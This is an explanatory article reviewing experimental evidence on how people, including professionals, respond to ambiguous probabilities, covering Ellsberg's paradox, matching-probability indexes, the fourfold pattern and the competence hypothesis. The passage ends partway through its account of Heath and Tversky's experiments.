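# How experts, officials and leaders respond to unknown probabilities: the empirical evidence on ambiguity attitudes

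## What ambiguity is and how attitudes toward it are measured

Ambiguity is uncertainty whose probabilities are unknown or only vaguely known. Risk is uncertainty whose probabilities are known, as in a lottery, a casino game or a draw from a bag of 50 red and 50 black balls. Most of the decisions that matter to a government or a company involve ambiguity, because nobody knows the chance that a treaty will hold or that a laboratory will reach some new technology before its rivals do. Since the early 1960s, economists and psychologists have studied how people respond to ambiguity, mostly by offering them bets. When a person thinks two bets are equally likely to pay but only one has a known probability, someone who prefers that one is ambiguity averse, someone who prefers the other is ambiguity seeking, and someone who doesn't care is ambiguity neutral.

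The economist Frank Knight drew the distinction in 1921, when he separated measurable from unmeasurable uncertainty. Many later theorists doubted, with some reason, that it made any difference to behaviour. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Leonard Savage in the 1950s proposed to infer people's beliefs from their bets. Someone who would rather stake a prize on England batting first in a cricket match than on Australia evidently thinks England is more likely to bat first. Savage proved that if a person's bets obey a few plausible rules, an observer can work out a complete set of probabilities from them, even for events without statistics. For such a person, all uncertainty is in effect risk. In reply, Daniel Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described a class of choices in which many reasonable people break the rules and, on reflection, want to keep breaking them.

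### Ellsberg's two-colour problem

Two containers each hold 100 balls, and every ball is either red or black. The first holds 50 of each colour. The second holds an undisclosed mix, with anywhere from 0 to 100 red balls. You win $100 if a ball of the right colour comes out, and nothing otherwise.

Most people do not care which colour they bet on, in either container. But when Ellsberg asked which container they would rather use for a bet on red, the majority chose the known one. When he asked the same about black, they chose the known one again. Now suppose that these choices reveal beliefs, as Ramsey and Savage proposed. Then

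P(red from known) > P(red from unknown)

P(black from known) > P(black from unknown)

Every ball is red or black, so the probabilities on each side add up to 1, and adding the two lines gives 1 > 1. No single set of probabilities therefore fits both choices. The same contradiction, with the signs reversed, applies to the small minority who preferred the unknown container for both colours. Ordinary caution about risk doesn't explain either pattern, because all four bets pay $100 or nothing, and a person who maximises expected utility would rank them by their probabilities alone.

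Ellsberg put the problem to colleagues under what he called "absolutely nonexperimental conditions". Some, such as the economist Paul Samuelson, stuck to the rules. Others, including Savage himself, broke them, saw the contradiction and stood by their choices. Letting people see a small sample from the unknown container (say two red balls and two black) made them slightly less reluctant to use it, but the pattern remained. *Preference and Belief* (Heath and Tversky, 1991) notes that many later experiments confirmed the basic preference.

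People still disagree about whether the preference is a mistake, but predicting what people will do does not require settling that dispute. A person who may choose which colour to bet on can toss a coin to decide. If the unknown container holds a share r of red balls, the chance of winning is then r/2 + (1 − r)/2, which is one half whatever r is, so the unknown container is exactly as good as the known one. Ellsberg noticed this and worded his questions to rule it out. Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist who had felt the preference himself, thought that people simply needed more practice with Savage's rules.

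Ellsberg's explanation was that people weigh the size of the prize, its likelihood and how good their information about that likelihood is. He called this third factor ambiguity. It depends on the amount, type and reliability of the information and on how far the sources agree, so a person with many conflicting expert reports may face more ambiguity than a person with one short but reliable report. His examples of ambiguous prospects were the results of research and development, the performance of a new president and the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent. These are much closer to the work of officials and executives than drawing balls from a container is.

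### Belief, risk attitude and ambiguity attitude

Ambiguity attitudes are easy to misread outside the laboratory. *Measuring Ambiguity Attitudes for All (Natural) Events* (Baillon, Huang and colleagues, 2018) addresses this problem, and an earlier version of the paper gives an example. Someone would rather win $100 if the price of copper rises tomorrow than win $100 if a coin lands heads. This preference could reflect ambiguity seeking, since the odds on copper are vague and the odds on the coin are not, but the person may just think that copper has a better than even chance of rising. An ambiguity-neutral person with that belief would make the same choice.

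Risk attitude is also distinct from ambiguity attitude. A person who takes a sure $40 over an even chance of $100 is risk averse, but the odds are fully known, so we can't tell from this choice how the same person would behave if they weren't.

An ambiguity attitude is what remains once both of these are out of the way: a difference in willingness to bet on known and unknown odds when the person thinks the two equally likely to pay. Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Source Theory*, describe a manager who thinks that parts from a local supplier and parts from a foreign one are equally likely to fail, and who still prefers the local supplier because it is familiar. (They treat ambiguity aversion as one case of this wider habit of preferring some sources of uncertainty to others.)

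Discussions of leaders often confuse the three. A chief executive who stakes the company on an untried product might overestimate its chance of success, like risk, or like ambiguity. The decision looks the same in each case, but the executives would respond differently to new information. A credible forecast that the product will probably fail should stop the executive who overestimated its chances, but it might not stop the one who likes ambiguity, who may accept poor odds as long as they are vague.

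### Matching probabilities

The usual way to separate the three is to ask for a matching probability, which is the known chance of winning a prize that a person finds as good as a bet on the ambiguous event for the same prize. The matching probability of an event that the person judges p likely is written m(p). If m(p) is below p, the person gives up some chance of winning to avoid the ambiguity, and if it is above p, they give up some chance of winning to have it.

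Dimmock, Kouwenberg and Wakker (2016), in *Ambiguity Attitudes in a Large Representative Sample*, measured this in a Dutch household panel. Participants chose between box K, with 50 purple and 50 yellow balls, and box U, with an unknown mix of the two. Drawing a purple ball won €15. Participants who chose K were offered a worse K in the next round, with 25 purple balls, while those who chose U were offered a better one. Repeating this for at most six rounds narrowed down the mix in K that made a participant indifferent between the boxes. A person who is indifferent between box U and a box K with 40 purple balls has m(0.5) = 0.40.

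Here p is 0.5 because nobody has a reason to expect one colour more than the other. Participants could switch to yellow if they suspected a trick, but only about 1% did. For p = 0.1 the researchers used a box with ten colours in unknown proportions and a prize for one of them. For p = 0.9 the participant won unless one particular colour came up.

Why does risk attitude drop out? Let U(x) be what the prize x is worth to the person, and suppose that they value a bet by multiplying U(x) by some weight for the chance of winning. The ambiguous bet is worth W(E)·U(x), where W(E) is the weight on the event E. The known bet is worth w(q)·U(x), where w(q) is the weight on a known chance q. At indifference

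W(E)·U(x) = w(q)·U(x), and so W(E) = w(q).

The value of the prize cancels out, so q doesn't depend on how rich the person is or how fast money loses its appeal for them. Any distortion that the person applies to known and unknown chances alike also cancels, because q compares the two. Dimmock and colleagues prove this for a broad family of theories. The result saves experimenters a lot of work, because earlier methods required them to estimate utilities and probability weights first.

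### Two indexes and a worked example

Matching probabilities at several values of p trace out a curve, and a straight line usually summarises it well enough:

m(p) = c + s·p, for p strictly between 0 and 1.

An impossible event still has a matching probability of 0 and a certain one has 1, so the line may jump at both ends. Two indexes describe it:

b = 1 − s − 2c (the aversion index)

a = 1 − s (the insensitivity index)

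On the line, m(0.5) = c + s/2, so b is twice the amount by which m(0.5) falls short of one half. A positive b means aversion on average across the range, a negative b means seeking, and zero means the two balance out.

The second index, a, measures likelihood insensitivity, or how flat the line is. A person who discriminates fully between likelihoods has s = 1 and a = 0, so each extra percentage point of likelihood adds one point to the matching probability. At a = 1 the line is flat, and the person treats all uncertain events alike. Insensitivity pulls matching probabilities toward the middle, so people give too much weight to unlikely events and too little to likely ones.

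Take a person with a = 0.4 and b = 0.1. Then s = 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and c = (1 − s − b)/2 = 0.15. The matching probabilities are

m(0.5) = 0.15 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.45

m(0.1) = 0.15 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.21

At even odds this person is averse, and would accept a known 45% chance in place of an ambiguous bet that they judge 50% likely to pay. At one in ten the same person is ambiguity seeking, and would turn down a known 20% chance in favour of an ambiguous bet that they themselves judge only 10% likely to pay. The switch comes where m(p) = p. Solving c + s·p = p gives p = c/(1 − s), or, in terms of the indexes,

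p = (a − b)/2a = 0.3/0.8 = 0.375.

This person seeks ambiguity when the likelihood is below 37.5% and avoids it when the likelihood is higher. So someone can be ambiguity averse on average and still be drawn to long shots, which is half of what researchers call the fourfold pattern. Asking whether a person is ambiguity averse is therefore a poor question unless it specifies a likelihood. If b is at least as large as a, though, there is no switch, and the person avoids ambiguity however small the chance.

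These numbers are close to real ones. Among the 666 people Dimmock and colleagues analysed, the average matching probabilities were 0.22, 0.40 and 0.69 for events with likelihoods of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, with a = 0.41 and b = 0.12. Individual results varied widely. The median m(0.1) was 0.10, which is exactly neutral, so the average was high because a minority gave very high matching probabilities for the unlikely event. The answers were also noisy. On two check questions about the even-odds bet, 20% and 34% of participants contradicted choices they had made minutes before, though a programming error made some of those questions harder than the researchers had intended. An average over hundreds of people can still be reliable with this much noise, but an estimate for one person would be much less so.

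Insensitivity affects decisions about moderately likely events as well as unlikely ones, and an aversion index alone does not measure it. A person with an insensitivity index (a) of 0.4 responds to only 60% of any change in likelihood, so a safety measure that cuts the chance of an accident from 40% to 30% feels to them like a cut of six percentage points rather than ten. Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2021) calculate in *Belief hedges* that someone with an index of 0.43 underestimates the marginal benefit of precautions by a factor of almost two.

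The straight line fails at very small chances. Taken literally, it implies that the person in the example would treat a one-in-a-thousand event like a known 15% chance, which is hard to believe. The same 2021 paper recommends keeping to events between 5% and 95% likely. Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu (2018), in *Zooming in on ambiguity attitudes*, ran an experiment on much rarer events and also warn against extrapolating to them from moderate ones. Participants could win or lose €300, a stake meant to make them think about such small chances. They gave too much weight to very unlikely events. So overweighting seems to persist below 5%, but the line can't reliably estimate its size there.

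### Measuring attitudes to real events

Symmetry determines p for coloured balls but not for a share price or an election. The copper problem then returns, because a high matching probability may reflect either a confident belief or a liking for ambiguity. Researchers could ask people for their beliefs, but the measurement would be only as good as those reports. The method that Baillon and colleagues published in 2018 avoids this problem by using events chosen so that the unknown beliefs cancel out.

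It needs three events of which exactly one must happen. In their experiment the events concerned the Amsterdam stock index over the length of the session, about 25 minutes: it falls by more than 0.2%, it stays within 0.2% of where it began, or it rises by more than 0.2%. The experimenter elicits six matching probabilities, one for each event and one for each pair ("falls or stays", and so on). Let ms be the average over the three single events and mc the average over the three pairs. Then

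b = 1 − mc − ms

a = 3 × (1/3 − (mc − ms))

A person's probabilities for the three events add up to 1, whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about Dutch shares, so the single events average 1/3. Each event belongs to two of the three pairs, so the pairs average 2/3. An ambiguity-neutral person therefore has ms = 1/3 and mc = 2/3, which makes both ambiguity indexes zero. A person is ambiguity averse if ms and mc add up to less than 1, and insensitive if they differ by less than 1/3.

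The person from the worked example can serve again, this time with a gloomy view of the market:

| Event | Belief (hidden from the experimenter) | Matching probability |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| Stays | 0.3 | 0.33 |
| Rises | 0.1 | 0.21 |
| Falls or stays | 0.9 | 0.69 |
| Falls or rises | 0.7 | 0.57 |
| Stays or rises | 0.4 | 0.39 |

The single events average 0.35 and the pairs 0.55. So b = 1 − 0.55 − 0.35 = 0.1 and a = 3 × (1/3 − 0.20) = 0.4, the values we started from. The experimenter never needed the middle column. If the beliefs were 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 instead, all six answers would change and both indexes would come out the same. (This is exact when the straight line holds. When it doesn't, the indexes are approximations.)

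Baillon and colleagues tried the method on 104 students in Rotterdam, with prizes of €20, and gave some of them only 25 seconds for each choice. The time limit did not change aversion, but it raised insensitivity from about 0.15 to 0.34. This suggests that the two indexes measure different things. Aversion is closer to a taste, while insensitivity is closer to a failure to take in how likely things are, which gets worse when people hurry. Without the time limit, students who did the task twice scored much the same both times, with correlations above 0.75 for each index.

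The students were not averse to ambiguity about the stock index and, if anything, slightly preferred it. One possible reason is that nobody suspects an experimenter of rigging the Amsterdam exchange, but people might suspect one of rigging a container whose contents are secret. Another is that attitudes to ambiguity vary with the source of the uncertainty and with how competent a person feels about it. Under either explanation, a person's attitude to coloured balls may not carry over to the uncertainties of their job.

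### Kinds of study, and what payment adds

Evidence about people who decide for a living comes in four main forms. In paid bets, participants make a series of choices like those above and the experimenter plays one of them, picked at random, for real money. In hypothetical cases, professionals read about a situation from their own line of work and state what they would do; an insurer might quote a premium first for a risk with an agreed probability and then for a risk whose probability experts disagree about. Survey experiments also use imagined situations, but researchers randomly vary one feature between respondents so that they can attribute a difference in average answers to that feature. In interviews, researchers ask people how they think about uncertainty. For example, Heath and Tversky cite James March and Zur Shapira's observation that many top managers who routinely bet on very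 uncertain ventures reject any comparison between business and games of chance.

Only the first kind of study normally yields matching probabilities, which cleanly separate belief from attitude. A hypothetical case can come close if it states the likelihood and varies only how confident the experts are in it. An interview cannot separate the two, but it may reveal that the managers never thought of their decision as a bet, which a list of bets would not show.

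Payment gives people a reason to think about their answers. Dimmock and colleagues tested its effect fairly directly in their Dutch study by playing one choice for real with half of their sample and offering the other half only imaginary prizes. The aversion index was 0.12 with real prizes and 0.07 without. The unpaid answers also seemed to reflect distrust as well as ambiguity aversion, and they were rarely significantly related to what people did with their savings. The researchers concluded that unpaid answers do not work well for such questions in the general public, and left them out of their main results.

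The difference was smaller in Heath and Tversky's experiment on general-knowledge questions. Paid students took more time than unpaid ones and got slightly more answers right (47% against 43%), but the pattern in their bets was the same. In *Measuring ambiguity preferences*, Cavatorta and Schröder note that experimental economists recommend paid laboratory sessions, but that these take a lot of time and money. They developed a set of survey questions as an alternative.

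The Dutch result is less damaging to studies of executives and officials than it first looks, because the gap between paid and unpaid answers came almost entirely from participants with little education. Unpaid questions usually work well with sophisticated people if the questions are simple. A €15 prize may motivate a student to think carefully, but it probably does little for a chief executive. Experimenters also cannot offer real stakes as large as winning a war or capturing a market, so studies of stakes on that scale have to rely on hypothetical questions.

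## Bets on drawn balls with small chances and with losses

Dimmock and colleagues point out that Ellsberg predicted as early as 1962 that most people would prefer the unknown container when a win is unlikely, for instance when a bet pays on only one colour out of ten. In 2011, he suggested that ambiguity aversion looked so common because experimenters had stuck to cases like those in his 1961 article, which were bets with a moderate chance of winning and no possible loss. Small chances might be different because, if a container holds ten colours in unknown proportions, the chance of drawing any one of them can't be much worse than one in ten but could be much better.

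Later experiments mostly bore him out. Trautmann and van de Kuilen (2015), in *Ambiguity attitudes*, surveyed them, and the results fit what researchers call the fourfold pattern:

| | Unlikely (about 10%) | Moderately likely (about 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | Seeking | Aversion |
| Loss | Aversion | Seeking |

The evidence for this table was weaker than it looks. *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception* (Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann, 2015) lists eight earlier studies that covered all four cases, of which five reported the pattern and three didn't. The samples ranged from 23 to 274 people, only some researchers paid their participants, and the designs varied both within and between studies. Differences in method could therefore have caused an apparent difference between gains and losses.

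### How one attitude can produce all four results

Insensitivity and aversion are together enough to produce all four cells of the table. Consider again the person with an insensitivity index of 0.4 and an aversion index of 0.1, who treats an ambiguous 50% chance of winning like a known 45% chance, and an ambiguous 10% chance like a known 21% chance. Suppose this person makes the same conversions for losses. A 45% chance of losing is better than a 50% chance, so they prefer the ambiguous loss at even odds. A 21% chance of losing is worse than a 10% chance, so they avoid the ambiguous loss when it is unlikely.

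These conversions depend on the assumption about losses. A consistent pessimist, who always leans toward the worse possibility, would treat an ambiguous 50% chance of losing like a known 55% chance, and an ambiguous 10% chance like a known 31%, given the same strength of aversion and insensitivity. This person would avoid ambiguity in both cases. Insensitivity alone makes people prefer ambiguity about unlikely gains and avoid it about unlikely losses. People would prefer ambiguity about even-chance losses only if their aversion to ambiguity about gains became a preference for it about losses, a reversal researchers call reflection. Dimmock and colleagues argue that this reversal happens and that insensitivity stays the same. Even-chance losses are therefore the best way to distinguish people who show reflection from pessimists.

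### One experiment with all four cases

Kocher and colleagues tried to remove the differences in method. They recruited 501 people in Germany, with an average age of 24.5, and gave each €20 to start with. Before hearing anything about the bets, each participant picked a personal colour from a list. An opaque bag with 100 chips was already in the room. An assistant had drawn the chips blindly from a much larger bag, so the experimenters did not know the mix either, and anyone could inspect the bag afterwards. The ambiguous bet depended on whether a chip of the participant's own colour came out of this bag. The known bet depended on whether a red chip came out of another bag, and participants knew exactly how many red chips that bag held. The bags held two colours for even chances and up to ten for one-in-ten chances.

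Each participant faced only one of seven bets, so nobody could compare gains with losses or large chances with small ones. In four of the bets, participants could only win €20 or only lose €20, with a chance of 50% or 10%. In the other three, they could either win or lose. Participants first chose directly between the ambiguous bag and a known bag with the corresponding chance. They then worked through a list of nine choices, in which the ambiguous bag stayed the same and the known chance rose from 25% to 65%, or from 1% to 25% for the 10% bets. The row at which a participant switched gave the matching probability. Only one part of the experiment counted for money, and a randomly chosen participant drew a numbered ball at the end to determine which.

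For the four bets that could only win or only lose, the results were:

| Bet | Chose the ambiguous bag | Close to neutral on the list | Chose the ambiguous bag, among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of winning €20 | 38.9% | 62.9% | 15.4% |
| 10% chance of winning €20 | 57.7% | 70.2% | 71.4% |
| 50% chance of losing €20 | 47.9% | 77.5% | 64.7% |
| 10% chance of losing €20 | 63.0% | 66.7% | 28.0% |

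The first column gives the fourfold pattern only weak support. About 70 people faced each bet, so a share near 50% is weak evidence of a preference. Ambiguity aversion for even-chance gains just misses the 5% threshold in the direct choices (p = 0.076) but is clear in the matching probabilities. The preference for ambiguity about unlikely gains is also significant only in the matching probabilities. There is no sign of any ambiguity attitude for even-chance losses. The only direct choice that passes the 5% threshold is the one for unlikely losses, where 63.0% chose the ambiguous bag although the pattern predicts aversion.

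Most participants had little or no preference between the bags. An ambiguity-neutral person switches either at the row where the known chance equals the ambiguous one or at the next row. This gives a matching probability of 47.5% or 52.5% at even odds, and 8.5% or 11.5% at one in ten. Across the seven bets, between 63% and 82% of participants fell in these ranges, as did the median participant for each of the four bets in the table. Some of these participants may have mildly liked or disliked ambiguity, because the list's steps of three or five percentage points were too large to reveal smaller preferences.

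The last column shows the fourfold pattern clearly among the minority who were not close to neutral. Their median matching probabilities were about 43% at even odds and 15% at one in ten for both gains and losses, as reflection implies. But this group had only 17 to 26 people for each bet, so the results are good evidence for the direction of the pattern but poor evidence for its size.

The near-neutral participants explain why the two columns seem to conflict for unlikely losses. Of the 73 people who faced this bet, 46 chose the ambiguous bag, and only 7 of those were among the 25 who were not close to neutral. The other 39 came from the near-neutral group of 48. If that group had been indifferent, roughly half of them should have chosen the ambiguous bag, as near-neutral participants did for the other three bets, but about 80% did. They seem to have had a slight preference for ambiguity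 that was too weak to show up on the list. A few people who strongly disliked ambiguity about unlikely losses were outnumbered by many who slightly liked it. A prediction of how a committee would vote on such a loss might therefore differ from a prediction of how much its members would pay to avoid the ambiguity.

Random answering doesn't explain the results. The list included a choice participants had already made directly, and between 73% and 89% of them, depending on the bet, chose the same way again. Among these consistent participants, only 17.6% chose the ambiguous bag for an even-chance gain. For the other three bets, their choices were statistically indistinguishable from an even split.

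The experimenters also measured attitudes to risk and found no significant correlation with attitudes to ambiguity, so knowing that someone takes big risks with known odds would not have helped predict which bag that person preferred.

The working paper's title described ambiguity aversion as the exception. *Ambiguity aversion is not universal* (Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann, 2018), the published version, summarises the results outside the classic case as "predominantly ambiguity neutrality or seeking". It seems right to put neutrality first. The experiment did not find ambiguity aversion for small chances or losses, but a model in which everyone seeks ambiguity there would fit the results no better than one that assumes aversion.

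### Bets that can win or lose

Most decisions in business, medicine or law can turn out better or worse than the starting point, so one might expect researchers to have studied bets of this kind first. They had largely ignored them, because a theory of universal ambiguity aversion gives no reason to treat them separately. The other three bets in the experiment had stakes of €10 either way:

| Bet | Chose the ambiguous bag | Attitude shown by the list |
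|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of winning, 50% of losing | 34.2% | No clear attitude |
| 90% chance of winning, 10% of losing | 58.0% | Aversion |
| 10% chance of winning, 90% of losing | 67.1% | Seeking |

The two methods produced the same result only for the bet with a 10% chance of winning. For that bet, the preference for the ambiguous bag was significant both in the direct choices and on the list, and it was stronger among the 13 people who weren't close to neutral, 11 of whom chose the ambiguous bag. For the bet that would probably win, participants leaned toward the ambiguous bag in the direct choices but showed ambiguity aversion on the list. For the symmetric bet, about two thirds of participants preferred the known bag in the direct choices, but the list did not confirm this preference.

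The result for the long shot also fits the fourfold pattern, which predicts ambiguity seeking for unlikely gains and for likely losses. This bet combines the two. The bet that would probably win combines a likely gain with an unlikely loss, and the pattern predicts ambiguity aversion for both, which may be why the list at least showed some aversion. At even odds, the pattern predicts opposite attitudes for the gain and the loss.

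Participants could not refuse to play, and both bags offered the same poor odds, with an average loss of €8. The 67.1% therefore reflects a preference for the bag whose probability of loss was unknown, not a taste for bad gambles. The experiment did not test whether participants would have taken the bet voluntarily.

### Two samples of the general population

Participants in university experiments are mostly young and educated. The Dutch household survey from the previous section reached a wider public, and Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating ambiguity preferences and perceptions in multiple prior models*, repeated it with a representative American panel. Their analysis covers 2,991 people, who could win $15. The researchers also added a hypothetical question about an even chance of losing $15. The table shows the shares of each sample that preferred the known box (averse)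 and the unknown box (seeking) in the first choice. The rest said they were indifferent.

| | Netherlands | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of winning | 33.5% averse, 49.4% seeking | 18.5% averse, 60.0% seeking |
| 50% chance of winning | 68.3% averse, 22.1% seeking | 52.4% averse, 37.7% seeking |
| 90% chance of winning | 53.2% averse, 35.3% seeking | 57.7% averse, 29.5% seeking |
| 50% chance of losing | Not asked | 33.6% averse, 39.6% seeking |
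| Aversion index (b) | 0.12 | about 0.05 |
| Insensitivity index (a) | 0.41 | 0.40 |

The insensitivity indexes are almost identical in the two countries, but the Dutch were more than twice as averse on average. In both countries, people switched from preferring the unknown box to preferring the known one as the chance of winning rose from 10% to 50%. This switch is much stronger evidence for Ellsberg's prediction about unlikely gains than the German experiment provides, because it comes from thousands of people and the opening choice does not depend on any list.

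The evidence on losses is weaker. Americans who sought ambiguity about an even-chance loss outnumbered those who avoided it by only six percentage points, and more than a quarter were indifferent. The average matching probability was 48.6%, compared with 50% for neutrality. A statistical test rejects equal aversion for gains and losses but does not reject reflection. However, the average American was only mildly averse to ambiguity about even-chance gains (48.2%), so there was little aversion to reflect. Neither survey covered unlikely losses, so the puzzle from the German experiment remains unresolved.

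The American researchers also fitted a model that shows how mild pessimism can produce a liking for long shots. In this model, a person who doesn't know the odds imagines a range of possible chances, and values the bet by a weighted average of the worst and the best of them. For the average American the range at one in ten runs from 6% to 46%, and the weights are 0.56 on the worst chance and 0.44 on the best. So

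0.56 × 0.06 + 0.44 × 0.46 ≈ 0.24,

which matches the observed average of 0.24. At even odds the range is 30% to 70%, and the same weights give 0.48, again matching the observed figure.

At one in ten, the range of possible chances extends further above the expected chance than below it. A box of 100 balls might hold up to 90 more winning balls than the expected ten, but at most ten fewer. In this model, a person prefers the known box at one in ten only if they put more than 90% of the weight on the worst case. So someone who picks the ambiguous long shot isn't necessarily an optimist. They may always put slightly more weight on the worst case than on the best and still choose it, because the best case is so much further from the expected one.

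The surveys seem to disagree with the German experiment about how common neutrality is. Only about one in ten people in either survey was indifferent at even odds, against 63% of the German participants. Much of the gap comes from definitions. Someone who would trade the ambiguous bet for a known 48% chance counts as averse in the surveys if they preferred the known box at the outset, while the German researchers would have counted them as close to neutral. Noise probably contributes as well. In the American survey 42% of participants contradicted an earlier choice at least once when the researchers checked. (It distorts the shares of averse and seeking people more than the averages, because a careless answer from a neutral person has to land on one side or the other.)

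Education doesn't seem to make people neutral toward ambiguity. College-educated Americans were more averse to it than others, and model estimates suggest that they also perceived more of it. In the Dutch sample, education, age and income were only weakly related to either index, although people who knew more about finance scored slightly lower on insensitivity. Older Americans were less averse than younger ones, which may reflect experience.

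People who like unlikely gains in ball draws don't necessarily like risky ventures. Dimmock and colleagues found that the more insensitive Dutch participants were less likely to own shares or a private business. Business ownership was two percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in the insensitivity index, in a sample where only 5.9% owned a business. The researchers' explanation is that insensitive people overweight the small chance of ruin as well as the small chance of a fortune, and that with shares, the chance of ruin matters more to them. Ball draws that offer only gains leave out the chance of ruin. This correlation can't show that insensitivity kept anyone out of business, but it goes against the simple idea that people who like ambiguous long shots in experiments are naturally inclined to start businesses.

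### Smaller studies

Baillon and Bleichrodt (2015), in *Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses*, also found the fourfold pattern when people bet on stock indices rather than drawn balls, although the study had few participants. *Ambiguity attitudes in the loss domain* (2018) covers only losses, and its results match the loss half of the pattern, whether people decided for themselves or for someone else. Chakravarty and Roy (2006), in *Risk, Ambiguity*, found ambiguity aversion for gains and mild ambiguity seeking for losses.

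Other results fit less well. *Risk and ambiguous choices*, an experiment at several Indian universities that varied likelihood and the sign of the outcome, found that ambiguity seeking was the most common choice overall. In a comparison across countries, people were generally ambiguity averse, though less so for losses than for gains, and showed little outright ambiguity seeking for either losses or small chances. Insensitivity to likelihood appeared everywhere in that comparison. It therefore seems to be the more robust finding, and whether it leads a group to prefer ambiguity seems to depend on how averse the group is to begin with.

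### Choice lists, small stakes and supplied money

A choice list can make people look ambiguity seeking when they are not. Some people who don't know what to answer switch near the middle of the list. For a one-in-ten bet, the middle tends to lie above 10%, because there is much more room above 10% than below it, so a person who switches there looks ambiguity seeking. Kocher and colleagues tried to limit this bias by placing the neutral row near the middle, but they did not remove it entirely, since the middle row of their one-in-ten list offered a known 13%. This gives some reason to doubt their result for unlikely gains, where the list showed significant ambiguity seeking and the direct choices did not.

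This objection is much weaker against the population surveys, whose participants saw one choice at a time. Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu tested it directly. Their experiment on very unlikely events had used lists to measure how much more weight people gave such an event on its own than as part of a larger event. They then ran an online test with single choices instead of lists, repeating the two measurements that had given their weakest results for gains. One measure fell from 0.15 to 0.05 percentage points, which is close to zero, and the other fell by about a quarter. Lists therefore exaggerate the overweighting of unlikely events but do not seem to create all of it.

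The stakes in most of these experiments were €10 to €20, and a one-in-ten chance of €20 gives people little reason to think carefully. Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu again offer the best check. They put €300 in cash in front of each of their 99 students, who faced chances of 0.5% to 3% if they thought all numbers equally likely. About a third were close to neutral, the rest overweighted the unlikely events, and no group ignored them. The overweighting was stronger for losses than for gains on two of the three measures that compare unlikely events with one another. Overweighting an unlikely loss means disliking ambiguity about it, so this result supports the part of the fourfold pattern that the German experiment left in doubt. However, €300 is a large sum only for a student, and each participant knew that at most one choice would count.

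*Randomize at your own Risk* sets out a different worry about paying for one randomly chosen decision. If a participant bets on an ambiguous event in one decision and against it in another, a random draw between the two removes the ambiguity, as tossing a coin to pick a colour does in Ellsberg's two-colour problem. People who see that they can hedge in this way may look neutral when they are averse to ambiguity. This could have happened in the population surveys, where participants bet both on one colour in ten and against one colour in ten, and Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu concede that it may have hidden some aversion in theirs. Hedging is a less likely explanation for the many near-neutral people in the German experiment, because each of them bet on the same colour throughout. It also cannot explain why most Americans preferred the unknown box at a one-in-ten chance.

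The treatment of losses is the hardest problem to fix. For ethical and practical reasons, experimenters don't take participants' own money, so they hand out a sum first and let people lose it. A participant who doesn't think of that money as their own may see a 50% chance of losing €20 as a 50% chance of keeping €20, which is a gain. Kocher and colleagues note that this would make a difference between losses and gains harder to find. If their participants had thought this way, they would have been averse to ambiguity in both loss bets, since a 10% chance of losing the €20 becomes a 90% chance of keeping it. The full sample showed no aversion in either bet, so this way of thinking can't explain the odd result for unlikely losses. It could still have reduced the difference between gains and losses at even odds, which was nine percentage points and well within what chance would produce in groups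 of this size.

The American survey avoided the problem by making its losses imaginary. Dimmock and colleagues defend this choice by citing earlier experiments in which using real rather than imaginary stakes changed people's answers about gains but not about losses. But the real losses in those experiments also came out of money the experimenters had supplied, so the results can't show how people would treat losses of their own money. Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu point to a more promising design, in which experimenters pay participants in money and make them lose time. People can't easily subtract time from money, so they are more likely to experience the lost time as a loss.

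## Bets on one's own knowledge or skill

Drawing a ball from a bag takes no skill, but the outcomes of decisions at work usually depend partly on what people know or how well they perform. People often choose to bet on their own knowledge or skill, even though the odds are vaguer than those of a coin toss and someone who disliked all ambiguity would avoid such bets. Heath and Tversky describe a 1971 experiment by William Howell in which winning required both a hit with a dart and a lucky spin of a roulette wheel. Howell varied how much depended on each part but kept the overall chance of winning constant. Participants knew the odds of the wheel but not their own hit rate, yet 87% of their choices favoured skill over chance. Ambiguity aversion should have led them to leave as much as possible to the wheel.

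Heath and Tversky proposed the competence hypothesis to explain such results. When people judge two bets equally likely to pay, they prefer the one in a field where they feel knowledgeable or skilled. This feeling depends on how much they know compared with what could be known, so reminding them of missing information weakens it.

Their main explanation is about credit and blame. A football expert who predicts a match correctly can take credit for it, and one who gets it wrong can call the result an upset. Someone who knows nothing about football gets no credit for a lucky guess but looks ignorant after a bad one. With a coin toss, there is little credit or blame either way. People should therefore like bets in their own field best, then bets on pure chance, and bets in unfamiliar fields least. (The protection has limits. Heath and Tversky accept that where experts are supposed to know all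 the facts, failure probably embarrasses them more than it does novices.)

This idea also covers Ellsberg's problem. Someone could know the mix of balls in the unknown container, but the bettor doesn't, and so feels ignorant. To test the idea without varying ambiguity, Heath and Tversky asked 184 people to guess whether a randomly chosen share would rise or fall tomorrow, or whether it had risen or fallen yesterday. The two guesses are equally ambiguous, but yesterday's answer is already in the newspaper, and 67% of people preferred to bet on tomorrow.

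### Heath and Tversky's experiments

In most of their experiments, participants made a prediction, stated how likely it was to be right, and then chose between betting on it and playing a lottery with that chance of winning. For example, someone who was 75% sure of an answer could bet on the answer or play a lottery with a 75% chance of winning.

In the first experiment, 55 students answered general-knowledge questions with four options each. When their confidence was 50% or lower, paid students bet on their own answer rather than the lottery 29% of the time, and unpaid students 22%. When it was 75% or higher, paid students did so 55% of the time and unpaid students 69%. The insensitivity that people show when betting on drawn balls would produce the opposite pattern, with students most willing to bet on their own answers when they were unlikely to be right. In a repeat of the experiment,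 when confidence was at least 75%, 70% of responses favoured the student's own answer even when the lottery's chance of winning was six percentage points higher.

Low confidence and ignorance go together in a quiz, so this result doesn't show which of them makes people reluctant to bet on their answers. Predictions about real events separate the two better. At the Republican National Convention in August 1988, 100 volunteers estimated George Bush's chances in 13 states and rated how much they knew about each. They were more willing to bet on their forecasts for states they knew well, at every level of judged probability. For their home state, 70% chose their own forecast over the lottery. Students who predicted football games over five weeks behaved similarly.

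In another experiment, Heath and Tversky tested long shots by asking 108 students open questions, such as which film would win the next Oscar for best picture, where even a well-informed guess would often be wrong. The table shows how often students preferred their own prediction to the matched lottery.

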